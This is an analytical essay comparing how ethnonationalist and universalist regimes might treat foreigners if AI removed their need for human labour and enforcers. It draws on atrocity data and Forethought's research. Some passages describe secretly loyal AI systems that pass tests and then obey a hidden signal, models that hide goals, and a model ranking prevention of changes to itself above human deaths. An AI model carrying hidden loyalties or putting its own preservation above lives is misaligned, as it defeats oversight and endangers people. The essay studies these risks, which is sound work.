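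Hoeffler's *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities* (2016) reviews nine large statistical studies and lists ideology among the main findings of only one, Harff's. War predicts killing much more consistently. About 93 percent of mass atrocities between 1900 and 2013 happened during civil wars. Hoeffler argues that armed groups often kill civilians for strategic and economic reasons rather than because of the civilians' identity. A group that depends on local people for food and money has a reason to spare them that a group with foreign backers or diamonds to sell lacks. The evidence on natural resources is mixed, however, as some studies link them to a higher risk of mass killing and others find no such link.

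The political scientists Frank Wayman and Atsushi Tago came closer to comparing types of regime. According to the online encyclopedia article *Mass killing*, they found that autocracies, especially communist ones, are prone to mass killing in general but less strongly inclined to genocide and politicide. Mass killing is the broader category and doesn't require an intention to destroy a group. Communist governments may therefore have tried to destroy a particular people less often than their high death tolls suggest.

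None of these studies provides much evidence about a secure government at peace. Harff's sample includes only countries in crisis, and a state strong enough to dominate the world might never have qualified for it. Stalin's national operations show that mass killing can happen without a civil war.

### Security, hatred and utopia

A correlation also does not explain how an ideology leads people to kill. Leader Maynard thinks people who kill mostly act on radical ideas about security, whereas the older view is that they act out of hatred or to build a perfect society. Leaders can present civilians as a threat, praise killing them as a tough, soldierly duty, and promise great benefits from it, all without envisioning a new society.

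His example is the Ottoman Empire, whose leaders feared during the First World War that Armenians would side with Russia. He argues that their ideology made genocide look like a sensible response to this fear. Most Armenians had done nothing to help Russia, and the government could have protected itself by much milder means. Other European empires had similar worries about their minorities and did not try to annihilate them. These facts count against the view, which a sceptic about ideology might take, that the genocide was a ruthless wartime precaution.

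Leader Maynard accepts the sceptics' point that few killers are true believers, but denies that this makes ideology unimportant. Suppose a policeman doubts that his Polish neighbours are spies, but arrests them because his colleagues expect it and his career depends on it. He is responding to social pressure, but the pressure is to arrest Poles in particular because the official ideology treats them as spies.

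Research on Rwanda, which Hoeffler summarises, supports both sides. In one north-western area, a survey before the 1994 genocide had recorded a single Tutsi, yet about 5 percent of the inhabitants died. Many of the victims owned more land than others or had a reputation as troublemakers, so some killers were evidently settling scores or taking property. But another researcher found that militia violence was worse in villages that could receive radio broadcasts inciting hatred of Tutsis than in villages where hills blocked the signal. Since the hills had nothing to do with anyone's politics, this is better evidence that propaganda causes killing than any of the comparisons between countries.

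If Leader Maynard is right, outsiders should worry less about whether a regime's doctrine praises or despises them than about whether its leaders come to see them as dangerous. His argument fits Stalin's treatment of Poles and Koreans very well, and it also applies to democracies. One of his four main cases is the Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities.

The theory fits some Nazi crimes less well. Backe wanted Soviet city-dwellers to starve because they ate grain Germany could use. Nobody was afraid of the psychiatric patients whom the Germans murdered in Poland. The older view explains the murder of the patients better, because the Nazis wanted to remake the population along biological lines.

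### Two centuries of mass violence

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by David Althaus and his co-authors, is closer to the older view. It defines fanaticism as absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil camps, and a willingness to use any means. Althaus and his co-authors collected the 116 wars, massacres and other events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. Together these events killed 266 million people, 181 million of them (68 percent) in the ten largest.

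They also sorted the deaths by type of government and by motive, using only events with more than 500,000 deaths. Together, those events account for 253 million deaths.

| Category | Deaths | Share of 253 million |
|---|---|---|
| **By government** | | |
| Totalitarian | 153 million | 60% |
| Authoritarian but not totalitarian | 76 million | 30% |
| Democracies and non-state groups | 24 million, by subtraction | 9% |
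| **By motive** | | |
| Fanatical | 174 million | 69% |
| Not fanatical | 40 million | 16% |
| In neither group | 39 million, by subtraction | 15% |

The published totals match the published percentages on this smaller base. The two figures for motive do not account for 39 million deaths, which presumably came from events with mixed motives. Depending on how one counts those, fanaticism played a part in between 69 and 84 percent of the deaths.

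In a comment under *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a co-author gives a good answer to the objection that the argument is circular because anyone who counts only intentional deaths is bound to find fanatics behind them. The co-author replies that governments also kill on purpose out of greed or strategic interest. Two of the ten largest events, the First World War and King Leopold's rule in the Congo, count as non-fanatical for this reason.

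The labels are a bigger problem. Althaus and his co-authors assigned the motives themselves, knowing how each event had turned out. They say that they are not historians and remain unsure about many cases. When an Indonesian reader brought up the anticommunist massacres of 1965–66, which Western governments had encouraged, the reply was that fanatical anticommunism had largely driven them. That may be true, but a label that can cover both communists and their killers doesn't distinguish between kinds of ideology. Like Harff's variable, it also puts Hitler and Mao in the same group.

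### Deaths under Mao

The data set omits famines that its compilers consider unintended. The largest one omitted under a communist government is the famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward, which they estimate killed about 30 million people. They count the famine in Ukraine because they think Stalin deliberately made it worse to crush independence movements. Historians still dispute his motive, so the contrast between the two famines is less clear than this treatment suggests.

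Mao Zedong's government also killed many people directly. By its own count, it executed 712,000 "counterrevolutionaries" in the early 1950s, and perhaps one or two million people died in the violent campaign to take land from landlords. Harff lists 65,000 deaths in 1959, when the army crushed a revolt in Tibet, and 400,000 to 850,000 in the Cultural Revolution. Some later estimates for the Cultural Revolution are about twice as high. An unknown number died in labour camps.

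The famine caused by the Great Leap Forward killed far more people. Mao launched the campaign in 1958 to industrialise China within a few years. Officials forced peasants into huge communes and took many of them off the land to make steel. Local leaders reported imaginary record harvests, and the state collected grain as if those harvests were real. Estimates of deaths by 1962 range from about 15 million to 45 million.

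Mao did not want to kill the peasants, whose labour he needed. But when his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in July 1959, Mao dismissed him and the requisitions continued. China exported about 4 million tonnes of grain that year, enough to feed 20 million people at 200 kilograms each.

Althaus and his co-authors argue that intentional killing is the better guide to the future, because it reveals what rulers ultimately want, while better technology should end accidental famine. That is a fair reason to separate the two, but the famine under Mao is also evidence of how he regarded people. The intentional deaths are evidence of negative regard, and the famine, in which he let people starve to meet a target, is evidence of regard close to zero. *Isolating the Roles of Religion Ethnicity and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (2021), by contrast, includes famines in which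 governments wilfully neglected policies that could have saved millions of lives.

Adding famines changes the share of deaths attributed to fanaticism very little, as the comment under the essay also says. The Great Leap Forward's 30 million deaths, which the comment attributes to fanatical zeal, bring the total to 283 million and raise the fanatical share from 69 to 72 percent. The famines of British India killed another 25 to 30 million people, and counting them as non-fanatical lowers the share to about 66 percent. They would change the democratic share more, raising it from less than 3 percent to roughly 11 if Victorian Britain counts as a democracy. Nearly all of these famines' victims were foreigners under British rule.

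### Ethnonationalist and universalist killing compared

The famine matters much more when comparing the two kinds of autocracy. The table below re-sorts some of the largest atrocities in the data set by ideology and victim. Its death tolls are common estimates and include only civilians and prisoners.

| Regime or movement | Ideology | Killings, camps and deportations | Famines it helped to cause | Victims |
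|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi Germany | Ethnonationalist | 11–17 million, including planned starvation | Included in the previous column | More than nine-tenths foreigners |
| Imperial Japan | Mixed, but ranked the Japanese first | 3–10 million | About 8 million, with others sharing the blame | Nearly all from outside Japan |
| Soviet Union under Stalin | Universalist | 3–4 million | 5.5–8 million | Mostly Soviet citizens, many from minorities |
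| China under Mao | Universalist | Perhaps 3–10 million | 15–45 million | Mostly Han Chinese |
| Taiping Rebellion, 1850–64 | Religious and universalist, but hostile to China's Manchu rulers | About 10 million, by both sides | About 10 million, including disease | Mostly Chinese subjects |

The Taiping war is hard to assign to either type, since the imperial armies that fought the rebels did much of the killing. Excluding that war and the famines, Germany and Japan together killed 14 to 27 million people, and Stalin and Mao killed 6 to 14 million. Adding the famines raises the totals to 22 to 35 million for Germany and Japan and roughly 27 to 67 million for Stalin and Mao. Which type killed more therefore depends largely on how one classifies the Great Leap.

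Comparing total deaths also makes regimes that fell early look less deadly. Hitler's government did nearly all its killing in six years, at 2 to 3 million deaths a year. Mao ruled for 27 years, and even with the famine included, the average was between 0.7 and 2 million deaths a year, in a much larger population.

The regimes differed more clearly in whom they killed than in how many. Nazi Germany killed perhaps half a million of its own citizens, about 0.6 percent of the population, mainly Jews and disabled people. It killed between 5 and 9 percent of the very roughly 200 million people in the countries it occupied. The regime was therefore about ten times as likely to kill someone in an occupied country as one of its own citizens.

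Stalin and Mao killed mostly their own citizens, but those citizens included ethnic minorities. Most of the Soviet famine deaths were in Ukraine and Kazakhstan, and most of the dead there were not Russian. If Harff's figure for Tibet is right, more than 2 percent of Tibetans died in 1959 alone. In China as a whole, however, the dead were overwhelmingly Han, the nation that Mao was supposed to be lifting out of poverty.

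So few of their victims were foreigners partly because neither man ruled many foreigners for most of his time in power. The main exception is eastern Europe after 1945, where Stalin dominated nearly 90 million people and killed a much smaller share of them than he had killed at home.

The deaths of Chinese peasants matter to outsiders because a state that ruled the world would make foreigners its subjects. A universalist ruler might treat them no worse than his own people, but that could still be deadly. Assuming 30 million deaths, the Great Leap famine killed nearly 5 percent of China's population, close to the lower estimate of the share killed in German-occupied Europe.

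## What AI would change about a state's need for foreigners

Every ruler described so far needed at least some of the people he mistreated. Mao needed peasants to grow grain, Japan's generals needed Javanese labourers, and Hitler kept more Soviet prisoners alive once Germany ran short of workers. Conquerors have also needed allies abroad, local people to help run conquered land, and obedient soldiers and policemen. These needs gave outsiders something to bargain with, even if they didn't make the rulers kind. AI could remove these needs, though probably not all at the same speed.

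### Foreign workers

A state can do without foreign workers once machines do the same jobs for less. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers AI that surpasses the best human experts and can control robots that fully replace soldiers and manual labourers. Forethought estimates that if such AI ran as efficiently as a human brain, a company could probably afford millions or even billions of copies by 2030, each working day and night.

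AI is taking over computer work first. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI was already writing much of the company's code, and that some of the strongest engineers he had ever met were handing over almost all their coding to it. He recalled that AI could barely write a single line three years earlier.

Automation of physical work is much further behind. At the end of 2024, the world's factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots, mostly arms that repeat a few movements, while about 3.6 billion people had jobs. Manufacturers installed roughly 540,000 robots that year. If they doubled that number every year, and each robot replaced one worker, replacing everybody would take about 13 years. Robots that worked three shifts would cut a year or two from this, and AI that designed and ran the robot factories might cut much more.

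Low wages may protect the poorest workers from being replaced for a while. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which mass production could bring below $1. The minimum wage for garment workers in Bangladesh is about 50 cents an hour, so a robot that cost 90 cents an hour would have to sew nearly twice as fast to be worth buying. A ruler who cared only about money might therefore replace German engineers long before Bangladeshi seamstresses. But he would gain only a few cents an hour from each seamstress, so he would have little reason to keep her alive.

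Being needed for a few more years also gives people only weak protection, as it did for the Jews who worked in the workshops of the Łódź ghetto.

### Allies and collaborators

Few conquerors have had enough people of their own to govern what they took. Britain ruled more than 300 million Indians with about 1,200 senior officials, who depended on Indian clerks, policemen and soldiers. Germany had only a few thousand policemen in France in 1942, so the SS relied on French police to arrest about 13,000 Jews in Paris that July.

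Collaborators can also refuse demands. In 1943 Bulgaria, a German ally, handed over more than 11,000 Jews from land it had occupied in Greece and Yugoslavia. But when the Germans asked for the 48,000 Jews of Bulgaria itself, politicians and the Orthodox Church protested, the government stalled, and nearly all of those Jews survived. Germany wanted to keep Bulgaria as an ally and did not force the matter, but the Bulgarians used this leverage only for their own citizens.

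Military planners have a rule of thumb that holding down a hostile population takes about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. For 7 billion outsiders that would be 140 million, about seven times the number of soldiers now serving in all the world's armed forces. No nation could supply that many without a great deal of local help. AI-controlled drones and robots might take their place, and AI could also do the work of interpreters, clerks and informers in any language.

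According to a leaked police bulletin, a computer system in Xinjiang flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region as suspicious in a single week in June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps. Identifying that many suspects would once have taken a huge number of informers. But the authorities still needed people to make the arrests and guard the inmates, and they had advertised tens of thousands of new security jobs over the previous year.

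Foreign allies may stay important for longer than local collaborators. One Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, and a Taiwanese company makes most of those chips. A state racing to build AGI needs such partners more than ever, so they could still demand promises about how it would treat them. But they would have to do so before the state could make its own chips, and they might not know how close it was to doing that.

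### People who carry out orders

A dictator needs other people to carry out arrests and killings. Forethought argues that people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and each depended on soldiers who would take part or at least stand aside.

AI could remove this check in three ways. The most obvious is through military robots that are openly loyal to the head of state. He could insist that they obey him as commander-in-chief, and engineers in a hurry might never decide what the robots should do if his orders broke the law. He would not need an army of them, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

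Another way is secret loyalty. Suppose the head of an AI company replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey him. He tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation does the same to its successors. Years later the army buys robots that pass every test and then turn on the government at his signal. Researchers have trained models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but in 2025 Forethought judged such deception still basic and easy to discover.

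The last of the three is exclusive access, in which a few executives or officials might keep the strongest AI systems for themselves and use them to design weapons, break into other people's military robots or plan a political campaign. Each of the three makes the others easier. For example, an official with sole use of the best AI could ask it how to bring in robots loyal to that official without the generals stopping it.

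A coup in the leading AI country could be a disaster for people far away. Forethought points out that the plotters might go on to control the rest of the world, and could then replace even their closest allies with machines. Even if the country had been a democracy a week earlier, foreigners would then depend on the private views of one person, who might never have published a doctrine on how to treat them.

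History gives only partial support to the idea that human conscience protects outsiders. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, who were his own countrymen, but the party imprisoned him and found other commanders. In July 1942 a German police commander in Józefów, in occupied Poland, offered to excuse men who did not feel able to shoot the town's Jews. About a dozen of nearly 500 accepted at once. Others found excuses as the day went on, and the rest shot about 1,500 people.

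Killing at close range distressed many of the men who did it, which was one reason the SS turned to gas. Killing also took men away from other work, left witnesses, and depended on officials who might delay or leak. Obedient machines would remove all these problems. They would make the most difference to a ruler whose own people were reluctant to kill.

Armies are cautious about weapons that choose their own targets. Drones have caused a large share of the casualties in Ukraine in recent years, but people still launch, repair and supply them. Forethought writes that today's military AI is designed to follow instructions, with human operators responsible for obeying the law. It recommends that governments buy from several suppliers, let outside auditors look for hidden loyalties, and divide control so that nobody commands enough machines to stage a coup. These rules could work in a state that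 wants to restrain its leader. In an established autocracy, the leader would decide whether to adopt them, and even a democracy could skip them during a war scare.

### The sum a ruler might do

The opening section gave a formula for when a ruler lets outsiders live. For a ruler who has no regard for them at all, it becomes a comparison of four amounts. He spares them if

*y* + *r* > *s* + *l*,

where *y* is what they produce for him, *r* is the cost of removing them, *s* is the cost of keeping them and *l* is the value of what they occupy, such as farmland, mines and rivers. (The letter *r* stood for regard in the earlier formula, which is zero here.) Replacing foreign workers lowers *y*. Replacing collaborators, soldiers and policemen lowers *r*.

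The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Situation | *y* | *r* | *s* | *l* | Ruler's gain from sparing them | As a share of his wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, wealth 100 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 5 | +7 | 7% |
| With AI, wealth 100 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | −8 | 8% |
| With AI, wealth 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | −8 | 0.008% |
| With AI, wealth 100,000, and *l* grows in step | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5,000 | −5,003 | 5% |

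Before AI, the ruler gains 7 units by letting the outsiders live, so he spares them even though he cares nothing for them. With AI, he loses 8 units by sparing them. If nothing else changed, he would have to give up 8 percent of everything he owned to let them live, and few rulers have given up that much for foreigners.

But the same machines would probably make him much richer. With a thousand times the wealth, giving up 8 units would take 0.008 percent of it, like someone with $50,000 giving away $4, so very slight goodwill would be enough. Very slight ill will would also be enough for him to destroy the outsiders, whereas poorer rulers often have to put up with people they hate. Even if the outsiders were still as useful and as hard to remove as before AI, destroying them would cost him 7 units, or 0.007 percent of his wealth.

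All of this assumes that *l*, the value of what outsiders occupy, stays at 5 while everything else grows a thousandfold. That may be badly wrong, because nobody can make more land, so its price tends to rise as people get richer, and data centres and robot factories need sites, metals and electricity. If *l* grew as fast as the ruler's wealth, sparing the outsiders would cost him about 5 percent of it however rich he became. Slight goodwill would then no longer be enough to save them, or at least to let them keep their land. A mildly benevolent ruler might expel them to land he did not want, at a fraction of the cost, and consider this generous.

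In the longer run *l* could shrink again. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a ruler who could build power stations and factories in space would lose almost nothing by leaving the planet to the people who live on it. Outsiders might therefore be worst off while machines could do their work but the ruler still had to get his energy and materials from the Earth. Nobody knows how long this period would last.

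Ideology can also raise *l*. Nazi planners wanted Ukraine partly for its grain, which a rich state could grow indoors or buy. But they also believed that a great people like the Germans ought to have its own farmers on land in the east, so cheap grain would not have satisfied them.

### Would greed make a ruler hold back?

Some economists would object that the sum overstates the danger of greed. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) concludes that a superintelligent AI that wanted only resources and gave human welfare no weight would usually stop short of taking everything from humanity. He is writing about an AI that nobody controls, but the argument began as a theory of governments and applies just as well to a government that wants only resources.

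Thompson starts with people who can punish theft, then considers steadily worse situations. If they can't punish theft but there are rival powers, they can flee to one that takes less, and the fear of losing them restrains each ruler. If there is only one power and they can't leave, it still has a reason to leave them something, because people who lose everything have no reason to produce more next year. The economist Mancur Olson made this point about bandits, who gain more by settling down and taxing a village than by looting it once and moving on.

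Let *S* be what the ruler gets by taking everything now, *s* what he can take in each later year from the people he has ruined, and *T* what he gets every year from a moderate tax. (This *s* is different from the one in the table.) Let *δ* be how much he values next year's income compared with this year's, from 0 for a ruler who ignores the future to nearly 1 for a very patient one. Taxing pays better when

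*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The left side is what he loses next year by looting, and the right side is what he gains today. If *S* is 10, *T* is 4 and *s* is 1, he taxes as long as *δ* is at least two-thirds. A ruler who expected to govern for centuries would easily have a *δ* that high.

In Thompson's model, people can also defend themselves by refusing to make more than they need to survive, even if the stronger party will meet them only once. The stronger party cannot steal what they have not yet made, so it may pay them in advance. Thompson adds that a slave-owner of this kind would have a reason to feed, treat and educate his slaves, and no reason to torture them if torture reduced their output.

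No one could punish a world-ruling autocracy, and outsiders would have no rival state to flee to, so they would depend on the ruler's patience and on what they could produce. The argument fails if they produce nothing of value. Suppose *s* is zero, and *S* is still 10 because they live on good land. If the yearly tax falls to 1, the ruler has to value next year's income at 90 percent of this year's before he leaves them alone. If the tax falls to 0.1, he has to value it at 99 percent, and if it falls to zero, no amount of patience is enough. Outsiders couldn't protect themselves by threatening to stop work either, because the ruler would not want their work.

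Thompson's answer is comparative advantage. A superintelligence might be better than people at both mining zinc and designing spacecraft, but every hour it spends on zinc is an hour lost to spacecraft, so it gains by leaving the zinc to people. This argument holds as long as the supply of machine labour is limited, but it does not show that people's work will be worth more than the food and land they need to live. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still pull ploughs as well as before, but tractors did the work for less than the cost of the horses' hay.

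Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people and harms them only as a by-product, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could offer it something to stop. But these people would have nothing it wanted.

The model is also a limited guide to governments because it assumes a ruler with no hatreds. Thompson's reasoning explains quite well why Sauckel wanted foreign workers fed, but it wrongly implies that skilled Jewish craftsmen were safe.

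### Preserving a view of outsiders

A regime's treatment of outsiders has often changed because the regime changed. Allied armies ended German rule over Poland, and the Chechens went home after Stalin died. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, lists what has brought down or changed governments, including foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and internal rebellion. It argues that AGI could make all of these much weaker.

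A world government has no foreign enemies. AI systems do not age, and machine soldiers and officials do not join revolts. New inventions would hardly help a weak group overthrow a power that controlled nearly all the factories and most of the minds.

The regime would also have to preserve its original beliefs. Written doctrine is a poor record, because later readers interpret it to suit themselves, as Khrushchev did when he freed the deported peoples in Lenin's name. Forethought suggests that a regime could store a mind instead. This might be a digital copy of the founder's brain, if that becomes possible, or an AI that had questioned him for years about how he would decide hard cases. An AI that preserved Stalin's judgment would presumably have kept the Chechens in exile in 1957 and for as long as the regime lasted.

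Copying protects such a record against damage. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of going wrong and the regime follows the majority, three copies reduce the chance of a wrong answer to about 0.03 percent, and five to about 0.001 percent. This works only if the copies fail independently, as they might in a fire or when a chip breaks. A persuasive argument could change all of them together.

The harder problem is an AI that changes its mind as it learns. Forethought proposes that the regime start a fresh copy for each important decision, tell it only what it needs to know, and compare its answer with those of other copies. A very cautious regime could also keep its AIs away from any philosophy that might change their values. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate such drift if it wanted to. But this assumes that someone has worked out how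 to give an AI the intended values, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. The claim is also only about what is possible, not what rulers will choose.

It is also uncertain how much death and old age have mattered so far. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and Communist China. But Forethought cites an analysis that found the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Rivals remove most dictators before old age does, so AI guards might be a bigger change than longer lives.

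Such a regime might not have to kill outsiders to feel safe. Forethought says that it could in principle replace the whole population with obedient AI, but that this would go far beyond what stability requires. It might instead assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting computing power that may match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so watching 7 billion outsiders around the clock would have cost about $600 trillion a year, or five times the world's output. The price of computing has fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, the annual bill after one decade would be between $2 trillion and $100 trillion. The lower figure is less than the world now spends on its armed forces.

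Forethought thinks much less surveillance would probably be enough, because the regime would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or escaping into space. This is mildly good news for outsiders if the ruler is coolly calculating, but less so if the ruler is as suspicious as Stalin.

A regime that believed foreigners had a right to their lives and languages could use the same methods to have AI systems protect that right long after its founders were gone. The methods work equally well for either view, so much would depend on what the rulers believed when they began using them.

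### Might the AI systems refuse?

Companies train today's models to refuse many harmful requests. Forethought does not expect AI in armies and ministries to be blindly loyal by default, because there would be pressure to make it follow the law and ethical norms as well as orders. If that pressure succeeded, AI could refuse more often than the policemen at Józefów did.

AI systems that obey the law would protect outsiders only if the law protects them. The Nuremberg decrees were laws, and Soviet deportations followed official orders. In its work on coups, Forethought tentatively suggests a firm rule that autonomous weapons must never fire on the country's own citizens. The weapons could then operate only abroad or against foreign invaders and hostile AI. This rule might protect a democracy from a coup by its president, but it would not make foreigners any safer.

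AI refusals would also be less independent than human ones. Among five hundred policemen, some may refuse an order that the others obey, but five hundred copies of one model will mostly respond to it in the same way. That could be a stronger check than human conscience, because the ruler might find that his whole force had refused at once. But he can test the model in advance and have it retrained until it complies, which he cannot do with human police.

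Models may also treat nationalities differently without anyone having told them to. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave language models thousands of choices between pairs of outcomes and worked out from the answers how much each outcome was worth to the model. To compare lives, they fitted a curve for each country,

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *U* is the value the model places on saving *N* people. They then asked how many people from one country had the same value as one person from another. For GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life. It also ranked American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. The same model may deny any such preference if someone asks it directly.

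The ratio of ten to one is less precise than it sounds. Because the curve is logarithmic, modest differences in value turn into large differences in numbers. If *a* is 1 for both countries, a gap of 2.3 between their values of *b* produces a ratio of ten to one, since ln 10 is about 2.3. A critic also noticed that a model could read the options as news about the world instead of as a choice of whom to save. For example, news that doctors had cured a dying man in a poor country might suggest that its hospitals were improving, which would benefit many other people too. When the critic reworded the question, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker.

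Later tests have found that the rankings depend heavily on the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with five models and 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented in seven world regions. They asked each question directly, and again as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order hardly changed, so saving a life still ranked above receiving money. But for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest, and the rankings of human lives were among the least stable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to itself above preventing a death in six of the seven regions when writing a school essay, but in none when asked directly.

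Trhlik and colleagues also compared how models rate countries on matters of taste, such as which has the more interesting culture. Models from France, China and the United States all leaned towards poorer countries, so a model does not automatically favour the nation that built it. For the Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026) asked newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which of two countries they trusted more and which they would rather see gain influence. Those questions are about states, and someone can distrust a government while valuing its people's lives as much as anyone's.

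Together, these tests are good evidence that models can treat nationalities unequally, but they do little to show that any model has a fixed ranking it would act on if it ran a police force. Even so, an AI that decided which of a thousand towns received medicine first might favour some peoples over others for years without any official ordering it or noticing.

A ruler who did notice could change the ranking. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and found that this reduced its political bias. They drew the citizens from US census data, so even this attempt to make an AI's values fairer left out people outside the United States. A government that wanted its AI to value its own people above everyone else could use the same method with a different assembly.

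## Which kind of regime would be worse for outsiders under AI dominance

If AI meant that a ruler no longer needed foreigners, their treatment would depend largely on his opinion of them. A ruler who considers them inferior seems worse for them than one who claims to care about everybody, but a ruler who feels responsible for all humanity also has a reason to interfere with all of it, and some people might be safer under one who ignored them. No state of either kind has ruled the world, so both sides of this argument rely on evidence from regimes that had enemies and shortages and mostly did not last long.

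### Why ethnonationalist rule might be worse

Under an ethnonationalist world government, outsiders could not join the ruling nation whatever they did. They could offer to work or promise to obey, but machines would do the work more cheaply and could force them to obey. They could still appeal to the ruler's conscience, but under his doctrine he owes foreigners nothing.

A universalist doctrine gives people more grounds for objecting to the mistreatment of outsiders. Soviet citizens could condemn the deportation of the Chechens by quoting Lenin, and Khrushchev did much the same 12 years after the deportation, when many of the deportees had already died. Still, a party that claims to serve all humanity has to explain to its own officials why it is mistreating part of humanity, and some of them may have joined because they believed the claim. By contrast, when the Nazi official Erhard Wetzel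 advised against killing all the Poles, he had to argue that Germans would suffer for it.

AI might make the wording of a regime's doctrine matter more. Stalin's 1936 constitution guaranteed citizens equal rights whatever their nationality or race, and within a year his police were shooting people for being Polish. An AI that enforced the constitution literally would have had to stop the shootings, whereas one that enforced the Nuremberg Laws literally would have continued the persecution of Jews. A hypocritical universalist may therefore leave behind rules better than his conduct. Those rules help outsiders only if he lets the AI follow them, and a ruler as watchful as Stalin would more likely train it on his own decisions.

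A universalist state can grow by converting the people it conquers, while an ethnonationalist state needs more of its own people and may want others out of the way. Nazi Germany could not find enough settlers, and this shortage might have protected distant peoples for a long time. AI could remove this limit by letting a regime manufacture members of its own nation. Althaus and his co-authors note that some fanatical movements have promoted high birth rates, as the SS did with its Lebensborn maternity homes, and suggest that such movements might use digital minds to multiply much faster.

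### Why universalist rule might be worse

In his memorandum of May 1940, Himmler proposed that schools for non-Germans in the east teach children to count to 500 at most, write their names and regard obedience to Germans as a divine command. He wanted to keep these peoples ignorant but had no interest in making them National Socialists.

A people living far from anything the ruling nation wanted might do fairly well under an ethnonationalist government that was indifferent to outsiders. Such a government might never send anyone to a village in the Andes. A universalist government would want to know what the village school was teaching, and if its leaders were certain that their beliefs were true, they might think it cruel to leave the villagers in error.

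Althaus and his co-authors give some support to the idea that ambitions differ in this way. Their examples of unlimited ambitions include the communist vision of world revolution and the jihadist group ISIS's hope of a global caliphate. In a footnote, they suggest that Russia and China today may have more limited aims, because both concentrate on territory they claim on historical grounds, though nobody knows whether either would stop there. But they also count Hitler's thousand-year Reich as unlimited, so an ethnonationalist doctrine does not guarantee limited ambitions.

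When anyone can join the ruling group, its rulers may also blame people who remain outside, which could turn indifference into hatred. A Nazi official thought a Belarusian was inferior by birth and could hardly blame him for it, but a missionary or a commissar may think that the same man has heard the truth and wickedly rejected it.

Joining a universalist regime's faith or party can be dangerous too. The Spanish Inquisition had authority over baptised Christians, so it could try a Jew who had converted and secretly kept the Sabbath, but it generally had no power over a Jew who had never converted. Spain expelled the unconverted Jews in 1492, so refusing to convert was not safe for long either. In Moscow, Stalin's police shot Polish Communists who had joined the movement voluntarily.

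In the past, people could often survive by pretending to believe, because no ruler could check what millions of subjects really thought. An AI that had listened to someone's conversations for years could guess their beliefs much more accurately. If a universalist regime demanded sincere belief, open membership might save far fewer people than it used to.

### When everyone is a subject

How a state treated people it already controlled is a better guide to how it would behave once it ruled the world. Its treatment of independent countries is a poor guide, because a world government would govern everybody and have no foreign policy.

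A universalist state's treatment of its own citizens, including minorities, is evidence of how it would treat outsiders. Stalin's and Mao's records look much worse by this standard, because most of the people they killed were their own citizens. An ethnonationalist state's treatment of the ruling nation is little evidence of how it would treat outsiders. Most Germans were in no danger from Hitler's police, but a Kenyan would learn more about his own future from what happened to Poles and German Jews.

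A commenter under *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* points out that China has given minority students extra points in its university entrance examination. Many provinces have been phasing the bonus out, but it is still evidence that the state considered these students capable of becoming full members, since it would otherwise have had little reason to offer it.

A regime's record at home also has to be adjusted for what AI would change. Much of the killing under Stalin and Mao had causes that might not exist under a rich and secure world government. If machines grew plenty of food, they could probably prevent another famine like that of the Great Leap Forward, even if the planners were just as foolish. Stalin's national operations grew out of fear of foreign powers. A world ruler would have no foreign powers to fear, although he could still imagine conspiracies. The Nazi plan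 to starve Soviet cities would also have lost its main purpose if Germany had had enough grain.

Abundance and security would not have removed the Nazis' reason for murdering the Jews, because Nazi leaders wanted a world without Jews. They also wanted German farmers on eastern land for reasons that had little to do with food. Universalist regimes had lasting aims too, such as ending religion or creating a new kind of person, but they could usually pursue these by coercing people without killing them. Abundance and security would therefore probably prevent a larger share of the killing by universalist regimes than by ethnonationalist ones. This is a good reason to expect ethnonationalist rule to be deadlier, but it is far from conclusive. The Khmer Rouge also had a doctrine that did not rank peoples by descent, yet they killed Vietnamese children whose parents' loyalty could no longer matter.

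### Fanaticism and the content of a creed

Althaus and his co-authors would first ask how fanatical the rulers are. They treat extreme ethnonationalism, totalitarian communism and religious fundamentalism as three forms of the same danger and do not say whether ethnonationalist or universalist rule would be worse.

They argue that the worst danger requires all three traits of fanaticism: certainty, hatred of a supposedly evil camp and a willingness to use any means. They imagine a "Bayesian Nazi" who revises his Nazi beliefs when the evidence changes, and so might stop being a Nazi. Someone who is certain of his beliefs but hates nobody has no motive for mass harm, and someone who hates people but rejects violence will not act on the hatred.

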